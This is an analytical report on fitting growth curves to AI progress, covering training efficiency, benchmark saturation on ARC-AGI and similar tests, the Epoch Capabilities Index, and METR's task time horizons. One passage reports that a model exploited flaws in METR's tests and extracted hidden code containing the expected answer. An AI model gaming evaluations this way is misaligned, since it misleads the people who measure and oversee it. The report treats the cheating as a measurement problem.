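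Human learning also leaves room for improvement. People see little data relative to the size of their brains, and much of that data is irrelevant to their work. Brains also face physical constraints that computers don't. Forethought multiplies guesses for seven such factors and gets 4 to 14 orders of magnitude, then cuts the upper end to 10 because some gains may overlap. The total is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. No recorded gain comes close, and Forethought acknowledges that the estimate involves a lot of guesswork.

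Forecasting models also differ in how progress slows near the ceiling. In a model from 2023, Epoch AI let efficiency grow exponentially and then capped it with the formula

A = l·(1 − exp(−v/l)),

where v is the uncapped exponential and l is the ceiling. At half the ceiling, efficiency still grows at 69% of its original relative rate, compared with 50% on a logistic curve. The slowdown therefore comes even later than on a logistic. The median ceiling in that model was about five orders of magnitude above the level of the early 2020s.

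Forethought assumes instead that r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. With u = ln(Q∞/Q) and a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away, its median values imply a relative growth rate proportional to

u^6.3·exp(−0.3u).

The growth rate rises by only 12%, peaking about a sixth of the way to the ceiling, measured in orders of magnitude. By the halfway point, it has fallen to about 55% of its initial value. Very close to the ceiling, it falls as u^6.3, so the final approach is even slower than on an Arrhenius curve, where the rate falls as u². Forethought says its way of modelling the decline could be too aggressive or too conservative.

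The next table shows how much the relative growth rate falls when efficiency rises by one order of magnitude:

| Distance below the ceiling, in orders of magnitude | Logistic | Gompertz | Arrhenius |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 16 to 15 | Under 0.001% | 6% | 12% |
| From 11 to 10 | Under 0.001% | 9% | 17% |
| From 6 to 5 | Under 0.001% | 17% | 31% |
| From 2 to 1 | 9% | 50% | 75% |

Six orders of magnitude below its ceiling, a logistic curve is indistinguishable from an exponential in any realistic data, even after decades of steady growth. An Arrhenius curve at the same distance from its ceiling would already be slowing noticeably. If efficiency were growing threefold a year at that point, the next factor of ten would take 2.5 years on an Arrhenius curve and the one after it 3.8 years, compared with 2.1 years each on an exponential.

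### Detecting a slowdown

Current estimates are far too imprecise to show this slowdown. On that Arrhenius curve, the yearly gain falls from threefold to about 2.1-fold as efficiency rises from six orders of magnitude below the ceiling to five. Both rates are well within almost every range in the table of estimates.

Suppose researchers measure efficiency three times, three years apart. Starting six orders of magnitude below the ceiling, the Arrhenius curve rises by 1.16 orders of magnitude in the first interval and 0.78 in the second. If each measurement has a typical error of a factor of two, the difference between the two rises is smaller than the error in estimating it. To detect the difference at about two standard errors, researchers would need to reduce the typical error to about 20%, or average the results for around 15 independent targets.

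The best measurements would come from training old and new designs on the same data at several scales each year, and recording the compute that each needs to reach a range of fixed results. This would separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data and show whether the gains depend on scale. The experiments should include several targets because progress on easy ones could slow first. Matching GPT-2, for example, requires some minimum amount of compute, and progress towards that minimum could slow while more capable models still had plenty of room to improve.

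Forecasters would also need figures for research effort. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the compute used for models released since 2024, along with their spending on researchers, experiments and AI systems that do research. Forecasters could then compare efficiency gains at equal levels of effort. Without these figures, they could miss an approaching ceiling because research budgets are growing, or mistake the effect of a shrinking budget for a ceiling.

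## Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a system's score is usually the percentage it gets right. That percentage cannot exceed 100, and the best systems are now close to 100 on several well-known tests. Forecasters can therefore use benchmarks to see how a curve behaves near its limit, whereas training efficiency may still be many orders of magnitude from its limits.

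The ceiling also limits how long exponential growth can last. A score of Q% can double only log₂(100/Q) more times, which is about five doublings from 3%, one from 50% and roughly a quarter of a doubling from 83%. If a score of 3% doubles every eight months, it reaches 100% after about 40 months, after which the curve gives impossible scores.

### The case for a logistic

*Large language models are not improving exponentially*, an essay from 2026, criticises four charts by Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School. Mollick had drawn exponential curves through benchmark scores and described AI progress as exponential. The essay works out when each curve would reach its ceiling:

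| Benchmark | Subject | Doubling time of the curve | Curve reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | – | End of 2025 |
| GDPval | Professional work, compared with human experts | 237 days | About 21 April 2026 |
| Pencil Puzzle Bench | Logic puzzles | About 3 months | April 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level academic questions | About 8 months | Early 2027 |

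On GPQA Diamond, where scores ranged from about 12% to 94%, the exponential overestimated the scores of all eight of the latest models, whereas a correct curve should have underestimated some of them. On GDPval the exponential fitted closely, but there were only five scores, and the latest gain, 12 percentage points, was the smallest so far. Pencil Puzzle Bench scores stayed below 10% for years, rose sharply within a month and then rose more slowly. The essay concludes that the four charts are evidence for logistic growth, and that this means AI will improve more slowly and then plateau.

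The essay judges the fits by eye and doesn't fit a logistic to any of the data. Its case is weakest on Humanity's Last Exam, where no model had reached 40% and the essay says a straight line would fit about as well as the exponential. Later scores support its case on GPQA Diamond but don't settle it on Humanity's Last Exam. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, lists a best GPQA Diamond score of 96.0%, so progress on that test is now very slow. The best score it lists on Humanity's Last Exam is 65.0%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. An exponential that doubles every eight months and reaches 100% in early 2027 would be between 55% and 70% in September 2026. The 65.0% falls in that range, but this is only suggestive, because the model had access to tools and Mollick's chart may have used scores without them.

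The essay also points out that better scores can come from higher spending. On Pencil Puzzle Bench, the leading system cost $8.08 per attempt, while a lower-scoring one cost $1.27. A curve through the best scores therefore reflects both better systems and higher spending.

### Ceilings that belong to the test

The essay's weak step is inferring a plateau in ability from a plateau in scores. The chess engine's expected score against an unchanging opponent also levelled off, even though the engine kept improving.

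The ARC-AGI benchmarks show the same effect in AI. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 uses interactive environments whose rules the system must discover by acting. ARC Prize's *Results*, the score list of the foundation behind these tests, includes two OpenAI releases from the summer of 2026:

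| Release | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| GPT-6, September | 95.0% | 99.95% |

The 2.5-point gain on ARC-AGI-2 might have suggested that progress was ending, but scores rose much more on ARC-AGI-3. The size of that increase depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, eight times GPT-5.6's score, with a harness that lets the model carry notes forward, and 99.9% with one that also preserves its reasoning between requests.

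By November 2026 the best ARC-AGI-3 score was 100%, so that test can't measure further progress either. Scores near the top of a test should be flat whether ability is still rising or has stopped, so only a harder test can distinguish the two cases.

### ARC-AGI-2 and the straight-line tests

The best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from almost zero to nearly 100% in 18 months, so the benchmark is a good case for comparing the logistic and Arrhenius curves. If Q is the score in percent, the log-odds of Q rise linearly over time under a logistic curve, while 1/ln(100/Q) rises linearly under an Arrhenius curve.

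| Date | Best score, Q | Log-odds | Rise per month | 1/ln(100/Q) | Rise per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 3.0% | −3.48 | – | 0.3 | – |
| December 2025 | 54% | 0.16 | 0.54 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| February 2026 | 84.6% | 1.70 | 0.65 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| July 2026 | 92.5% | 2.51 | 0.17 | 12.8 | 1.4 |
| September 2026 | 95.0% | 2.94 | 0.24 | 19.5 | 3.7 |
| November 2026 | 95.8% | 3.13 | 0.07 | 23.3 | 1.5 |

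The scores for December and from July onward come from ARC Prize, and OpenAI also reports the 95.0% for September. The scores for May 2025 and February 2026 are less well documented. An earlier February record was 72.9%. The other columns are this report's own calculations from the six scores. Different systems achieved these scores, at different costs.

The log-odds rose much more slowly after February 2026, so the approach to 100% has been slower than logistic. The share of tasks that the best system failed halved about every 2.7 months between December and July, but it fell only from 5.0% to 4.2% between September and November, a pace that would take ten months to halve it. Leaving out the two less certain scores doesn't change this result.

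The Arrhenius test is less clear. Over the whole period the line steepens, so scores rose faster than an Arrhenius curve can. Most of the steepening happened before February 2026, and since then the monthly rise has fluctuated without a steady trend.

A small out-of-sample test gives a similar answer. The next table uses curves through the December and July scores only:

| | Actual | Exponential | Logistic | Arrhenius |
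|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 95.0% | 106% | 95.7% | 93.8% |
| November 2026 | 95.8% | 128% | 98.1% | 95.0% |

The logistic is slightly closer in September and the Arrhenius curve is clearly closer in November. But this Arrhenius curve starts in early November 2025, about six months after systems had scored 3%. If the curve starts in May 2025 instead and passes through the December score, it predicts only 80% for November 2026. The Arrhenius curve for SAT solvers had the same problem with its start date. Here too, a mix of easy and very hard tasks could explain the long tail.

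The last differences are also small enough to be noise. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 88.3% on ARC-AGI-2 at one reasoning setting and 90.4% at a higher one. In log-odds, this gap is larger than the whole improvement in the record between September and November. On the 120 public tasks, the model solved three at the lower setting that it failed at the higher one, so luck plays a part. One task in 120 is worth 0.8 points, which is the difference between the September and November records.

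Cost affects scores even more. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported that a system built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% at about $30 per task, the best commercial model scored 37.6% at $2.20, and the winner of its public contest scored 24% at $0.20. A curve of the best scores at $0.20 per task would therefore differ from a curve of the best scores at any price. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as a model gets more time to reason, so part of the flattening may reflect diminishing returns to spending.

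### Faulty questions and false ceilings

All these calculations assume that scores can reach 100%, but faulty questions can lower that maximum. OpenAI found such faults when it audited SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and Epoch AI had to correct FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems.

In a coding benchmark, a system solves a problem if its code passes a set of automatic tests. If the tests require a detail that the problem description never mentions, a correct solution can fail. If 10% of the problems have this fault, a perfect programmer would score about 90%, or more with lucky guesses. A system trained on the expected answers could score higher than the perfect programmer, so a score above 90% doesn't prove that the problems are sound.

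The answer key of a mathematics benchmark may contain errors. Correcting them raises the ceiling, so scores from before and after the correction don't belong on one curve. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version of FrontierMath's hardest tier. Unless the model reproduced wrong answers in the key, at most 2.4% of those problems can still be faulty. A score therefore sets a minimum for the ceiling, though this minimum is of little use when the score is low.

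ARC-AGI-1 may have a ceiling just below 100%. Ten entries on ARC Prize's list, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, scored exactly 98.5% between June and November 2026, and no entry scored higher. Every system may be failing on the same few tasks, either because they are unusually hard or because they are faulty. The total scores aren't enough to tell which. On a logistic plot with a ceiling of 100%, progress stops in June. If the ceiling is set to 98.5% instead, these ten scores have infinite log-odds and can't be plotted.

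A small mistake about the ceiling can also reverse the verdict on which curve fits. The next table repeats the two ARC-AGI-2 tests with an assumed ceiling of 96.5%:

| Assumed ceiling | Logistic test, rise per month: December–July | July–November | Arrhenius test, rise per month: December–July | July–November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 | 0.14 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 96.5% | 0.41 | 0.41 | 3.1 | 26 |

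With a ceiling of 100%, the logistic line flattens and the Arrhenius line steepens moderately. With a ceiling of 96.5%, the logistic curve fits perfectly and the Arrhenius curve fits badly. The choice between the curves therefore depends on whether the ceiling is 96.5% or 100%, and no AI system has yet scored in that range.

Evidence from outside the fit favours the higher ceiling. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a study in which two to ten members of the public attempted each ARC-AGI-2 task. At least two of them independently solved each task, which would be unlikely if the answer key contained many mistakes. Individual scores are a poorer guide to the ceiling, since two people who took the private ARC-AGI-1 test scored 97% and 98% but together solved every task.

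### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark lasts long enough to show a long-run trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, joins many of them together with the method of Ho and colleagues, in which one underlying ability determines a system's score on every test through the logistic formula introduced earlier:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))).

C is the system's capability and D is the test's difficulty, the capability at which a system scores 50%. The slope α depends on how similar the questions are in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a system from failing most to passing most of them, so α is large.

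Two imaginary tests show how this works. Both have α = 5, and the capabilities are published estimates:

| System | Capability, C | Score on easier test (D = 1.5) | Score on harder test (D = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 62% | 1% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 95% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 99.7% | 68% |

The easier test barely separates the two newer systems, and the harder one barely separates the two older ones. Because all three systems took both tests, a computer can estimate each system's capability and each test's difficulty on one scale. The systems don't all need to take the same tests, as long as the sets of tests they take overlap enough. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations of system and test, and left out systems with results on three or fewer tests.

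The leading score on the ECI has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, or roughly 0.5 to 0.6 units a year on the scale in the table. At 0.55 units a year, the leading systems would take eight years to go from 10% to 90% on a test with α = 1, but one year on a test with α = 8. How quickly a benchmark saturates therefore depends on both the pace of AI progress and how the benchmark's designers spread the difficulty of the questions.

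A single capability score can't describe every skill. Some Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified than their score predicts and worse on a test of identifying where images were taken, while several Gemini models show the opposite pattern. Estimates for the newest tests are also less reliable because most systems still score near zero on them, and Ho and colleagues think the method overstates their difficulty.

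They also checked whether companies had trained their systems to do well on famous benchmarks. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on tests that leading companies publicise than on tests they don't, equivalent to less than three months of progress. Random divisions of the tests often produced gaps of similar size, so the difference could be due to chance. The overall trend is fairly robust. When the researchers repeatedly dropped a random selection of tests, 95% of the resulting estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year.

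The logistic response is harder to confirm. Ho and colleagues tried replacing it with a straight line clipped at 0% and 100%. The logistic explained 86.4% of the variation in scores and the clipped line 86.8%, and the two predicted scores left out of the fit about equally well. Even this large collection of scores can't show whether scores level off gradually near a test's ceiling or rise linearly until they reach it.

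### The change of pace in 2024

To look for an acceleration, Ho and colleagues fitted two joined straight lines to the capabilities of the leading systems, with the meeting point also fitted to the data. In the best fit, the lines met in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 units a year after it, 1.95 times as fast. They had decided to count only a doubling as a detected acceleration, so the result narrowly missed their threshold. When they included sparse data from before 2023, the later rate was about 1.7 times the earlier one.

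On simulated data with no acceleration, the method still detected acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% of the time when the data were noisy. A result that narrowly fails the test is therefore modest evidence of acceleration. METR's series on task length, which also seems to have sped up in 2024, adds some support.

Epoch AI later compared eight curves using a stricter method. After each round of predictions, it added one more observation and fitted every curve again. The curves included a single straight line, a line with one bend, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models fitted best. In that fit, reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

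The cause of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself, because around the time reasoning models appeared, developers also let models use more compute per question and trained them more by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. The records that accelerated draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically. A fourth record, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. However, WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

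Two straight lines fitted to the scores imply that the faster pace will stay constant, while an exponential or a hyperbola implies that it will keep rising. Several of these curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so the scores are much stronger evidence for a speed-up in 2024 than for any claim about whether the pace will keep rising.

### Reading a straight line on the index

If capability keeps rising in a straight line, a forecaster can estimate when the leading systems will pass 50% or 90% on an existing test, provided the test's difficulty and slope are known and its questions are sound. The yearly gains may differ in practical value, though, and the pace may not hold if spending slows, since growing budgets helped produce it.

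A straight line on the index doesn't show whether AI progress is linear or exponential either. As with chess ratings and odds, both descriptions fit the same history. When C rises by 0.55 units a year, K = exp(C) grows exponentially, by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Both scales predict the same scores, so no benchmark result could favour one over the other.

Changes in the slope are more informative. If K grows exponentially, C rises in a straight line. If K follows a logistic curve, C rises in an almost straight line until K nears its ceiling, then flattens. If K follows an Arrhenius curve, the yearly gain in C shrinks from the start. The line cannot become steeper in any of these cases. If capability accelerated in 2024, no single curve of these three kinds describes K both before and after that year, although a new curve that began with reasoning models might describe K since then.

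## The length of tasks AI can complete

Unlike a benchmark score, METR's time horizon has no maximum, because people can always set a longer task. In practice, METR can only measure horizons up to about the length of its longest tasks. Researchers have fitted both exponential and logistic curves to METR's data and reached opposite forecasts.

### From task times to a time horizon

METR's suite contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours, and a computer can score all of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals with about five years of experience to attempt most of the tasks, then uses the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task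 counts as two hours long. For tasks without a reliable human time, METR relies on estimates.

Each AI model then attempts every task several times. METR (2026), in a March post on its modelling assumptions, gives the curve it fits to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t))).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A computer searches for the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Many tasks are near-copies of one another, so METR gives each task in a family of n similar tasks a weight of 1/√n.

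Suppose a model has h = 2 hours and β = 0.6. It then succeeds on 70% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 30% of eight-hour tasks. Solving the formula for p = 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h·(1/4)^(1/β), or only 12 minutes. This logistic curve describes one model across tasks of different lengths, so it doesn't show whether h itself follows a logistic curve over the years.

The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the AI works on it. AI agents usually finish faster than people do. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer.

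### The series

The first five rows below come from the January 2026 release of the current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, by METR (2026).

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
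| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in these calculations. Its software had penalised steep curves, which flattened every fit and raised the horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction but the five rows above it don't, so the jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is probably a little larger than the table shows.

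Other reasonable choices would also change the result for Opus 4.6. Leaving out the public tasks lowers its horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Using alternative success curves lowers recent models' horizons by up to 35%. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these decisions. People have completed only five of the 31 tasks it lists at eight hours or more.

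Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves, and the strongest models fail few of the tasks in the suite.

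Cheating made the next measurement less certain. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model it had evaluated in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Depending on how METR treats such attempts, the model's horizon is from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours. These estimates differ by a factor of 24, which is more than a year of progress at the fastest pace METR has estimated.

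On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information as reporting that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are secondhand and based on different tasks from those behind the table.

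### The case for an exponential

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, reported in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and explained 98% of the variation among the leading models on a logarithmic axis. METR predicted that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month.

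The newer suite gives shorter doubling times for recent years:

| Models included | Doubling time | Equivalent growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR rejects a logistic trend because it has seen no slowdown. The exponential pattern also seems to extend beyond software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar trends for tasks such as self-driving and operating a computer, although the length of tasks AI can complete differs greatly between domains and much of that data is less reliable.

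### A logistic with its inflection in the past

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a February 2026 paper by Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania, disputes the exponential trend. It fits a logistic curve to METR's older estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, using the horizons themselves instead of their logarithms. On the best-fitting curve, the absolute gains shrink after an inflection point on 6 June 2025.

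The paper plots the ceiling without giving its value, but the ceiling must be twice the level at the inflection. METR's older estimates were 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 minutes for Grok 4 in July, which puts the level at the inflection at about 103 minutes and the ceiling a little above 200 minutes.

Ge and colleagues also built a model with two parts:

h = γ₁·base·(1 + γ₂·reasoning).

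"Base" is the ability that a model gets from its general training, and "reasoning" is the extra ability of reasoning models. They tried logistic, exponential and flexible curves (splines) for both parts, then compared the errors:

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two parts, both logistic | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
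| Two parts, both splines | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two parts, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The last column is the square root of the error. The errors are assumed to be in minutes, because a typical miss of five hours would exceed every horizon in the data.

In the two-part logistic model, base ability reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024, soon after the first reasoning model appeared. Reasoning ability would reach its inflection point on 6 June 2026. The model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential curve until about July 2026, then flattens.

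Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they tested every curve on the data they had used to fit it, and that their two-part models have more parameters than METR's. They don't consider the comparison between their single logistic and METR's model fair, because they fitted the logistic by minimising errors in the horizons, while METR minimised errors in the logarithms of the horizons. They consider continued exponential growth plausible, and say they aimed to show that a plateau is plausible too.

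### Minutes or logarithms

The choice of error scale explains much of the disagreement. Suppose a curve is 20% too high for two models in the older data:

| Model | Horizon | Error | Squared error | Error in the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.4 minutes | 1.1 minutes | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 minutes | 35 minutes | about 1,200 | 0.18 |

Measuring squared error in minutes gives the newer model about 1,000 times as much weight, so the fit depends almost entirely on the latest few models. Nearly any smooth curve looks straight over a short period, and the middle of a logistic is nearly straight too, so a logistic fits these models easily.

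The curve fits the early models poorly. A logistic with this inflection date and ceiling that also passes through GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives GPT-4 a horizon of a few seconds, while METR had measured 5.4 minutes. That miss adds no more to the total squared error, measured in minutes, than a 3% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would.

METR's confidence intervals are a reason to fit curves to the logarithms of task lengths. The intervals for GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 both run from about half the estimate to twice the estimate. When the uncertainty is proportional to the measurement, an error of a given percentage should count equally for every model. It is reasonable to give recent models more weight, since GPT-2's result may be of little use in predicting how reasoning models will improve, but a forecaster can do this by dropping the old models and still fitting to the logarithms for the rest.

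### What happened after the forecast

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was not in the data that Ge and colleagues used. Its horizon on METR's older tasks was 289 minutes, already above the fitted ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. But the confidence interval started at 110 minutes, so this result alone was weak evidence against that ceiling.

Later models have only been measured on the newer tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives about 310 minutes, or just over five hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, although the low end of its interval is close to the adjusted ceiling. Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, three times the adjusted ceiling. Even with METR's warnings about long horizons, a plateau at five hours is hard to defend.

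In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander uses the forecast as his leading example of a plateau predicted too early. He agrees that every exponential must end, but objects that this gives no reason to expect the end just when somebody fits a curve. He argues that anyone who predicts a plateau should either explain what will cause it or treat the trend as a mystery and apply Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they have lasted so far.

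Alexander dates the trend from 2019, so in 2026 it was seven years old. Under the version of the rule he uses, a trend that has lasted T years has probability T/(T + s) of lasting another s years. This gives the trend a 22% chance (1 − 7/9) of ending within two years.

That figure depends heavily on the start date. Alexander's own version of the rule measures a trend's age from the last time it changed shape, and METR's doubling times suggest a change around the start of 2024. Under the rule, a two-year-old trend has a 50% chance of ending within the next two years. "Ending" here is any change of shape, which could be an acceleration or a plateau.

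A later version for the ICML machine-learning conference replaces the question in the paper's title with a denial, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026). Its abstract still claims that the inflection point has passed, and also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

### Growth through breakthroughs

The failure of one ceiling doesn't refute the broader argument that continued growth needs new breakthroughs. Ge and colleagues base it on the theorem described earlier, about the product of k logistic curves. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) and a spacing α of at least 2 between inflections, the product is

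f(x) = σ(x − α)·σ(x − 2α)·…·σ(x − kα).

Before x = 0, the product stays within a factor of five of an exponential with growth rate k. After the last inflection, it is always at least a quarter of its ceiling. In between, it is roughly

f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2)·(k − x/α)²).

Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives a relative growth rate of k − x/α, so the doubling time can only lengthen.

METR's doubling times have shortened, so the theorem doesn't describe the series as it stands. The two-part model can, because it allows a new technique to speed up progress for a time. The "1 +" in its formula keeps the bracket equal to 1 until reasoning appears, so the bracket doesn't affect growth at first. When reasoning starts to improve rapidly, the bracket grows and raises the total growth rate, which falls again as reasoning matures.

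The reported horizon of about a work week in November 2026 shows no sign of the flattening that the two-part model predicted from July. The model's defenders could answer that another breakthrough has arrived. That might be true, but a forecaster who can identify breakthroughs only afterwards can explain any outcome. To make the argument testable, somebody would have to specify in advance which techniques count as breakthroughs and when the gains from each should run out.

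*METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January release, comes closer to this. It links the recent fast growth to the rising share of compute that developers spend on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. That share can't keep multiplying once it is large, so the post predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

### Testing the three curves

If the doubling time has really shortened, none of the three curves can describe the whole series, because none allows the relative growth rate to rise. When a logistic is fitted to points that bend upwards on a logarithmic scale, its ceiling tends to infinity and the curve becomes an exponential.

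The next table shows how far off each curve is. All three pass through the horizons of GPT-4 and GPT-5. The logistic curve uses the adjusted ceiling of 310 minutes, and the Arrhenius curve starts in February 2019, when GPT-2 appeared. These are calculations from METR's figures, not published fits. They use 1 April 2026 as the date for Mythos Preview.

| Model | Reported, hours | Exponential | Logistic | Arrhenius |
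|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 8.4 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 | 10.8 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 40 | 22 | 5.0 | 9.6 |

The Arrhenius curve is closest for Opus 4.5, and its forecast for Opus 4.6 is within METR's wide interval. After that, its forecasts are far too low, and the exponential is closest, though it is also too low each time. The last row deserves the least weight because its value is a secondhand "work week", converted here to 40 hours, and comes from a different set of tasks.

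The Arrhenius curve improves with an earlier start date. Starting in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that launched AI as a field, it forecasts 8.1 hours for Opus 4.6, almost the same as the exponential's forecast. But its ceiling rises from about two working years to 10⁵² minutes, far longer than the age of the universe. That is too high to have any practical meaning, so the curve is effectively an exponential.

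### Faster than exponential?

The doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days suggest that the relative growth rate is rising, but some of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. For models since 2024, METR's older suite gave 109 days and the newer one 89. The newer suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the slope steeper without any change in the models. Lee (2026) concludes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the acceleration in early 2026 might be a statistical artifact, citing the interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

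Human task time may also be an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, even though both are tenfold increases.

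This could explain some of the fast growth after GPT-4, whose horizon was 3.5 minutes, but it can't explain the later gains. If anything, Fithian's result makes those more impressive. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from one hour to about 12 hours in less than a year, doubling every 97 days, on tasks where he found no such shortcut.

Steady acceleration would keep shortening the doubling time, but the evidence for that is weaker. The doubling time reported in November 2026 was 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is longer than METR's January estimate of 89 days. The two estimates are based on different tasks, so they don't rule out further acceleration, but they fit a single change of pace around 2024 at least as well.

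Forecasts of continual acceleration have had mixed results. The AI 2027 scenario, a widely read forecast from 2025, includes a curve that rises faster than exponentially and puts the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of that year. After GPT-5 reached only 25 minutes in August, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) called this strong evidence against the curve and doubted that any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon in 2025. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Mythos Preview reached about four hours in early 2026, so the curve was too early by months rather than years.

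The strongest recent evidence of acceleration comes from a different measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon doubles every four months. At 1.9 times that pace, it would double about every two months.

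The finding depends partly on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that these internal models rule out a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace, though he concedes that the public models alone could be read that way. But a faster pace at one company doesn't mean the whole frontier has sped up. Naam notes that part of Anthropic's rise was catching up with its competitors, and Marcus observes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos was close to the existing trend on Epoch AI's broader index.

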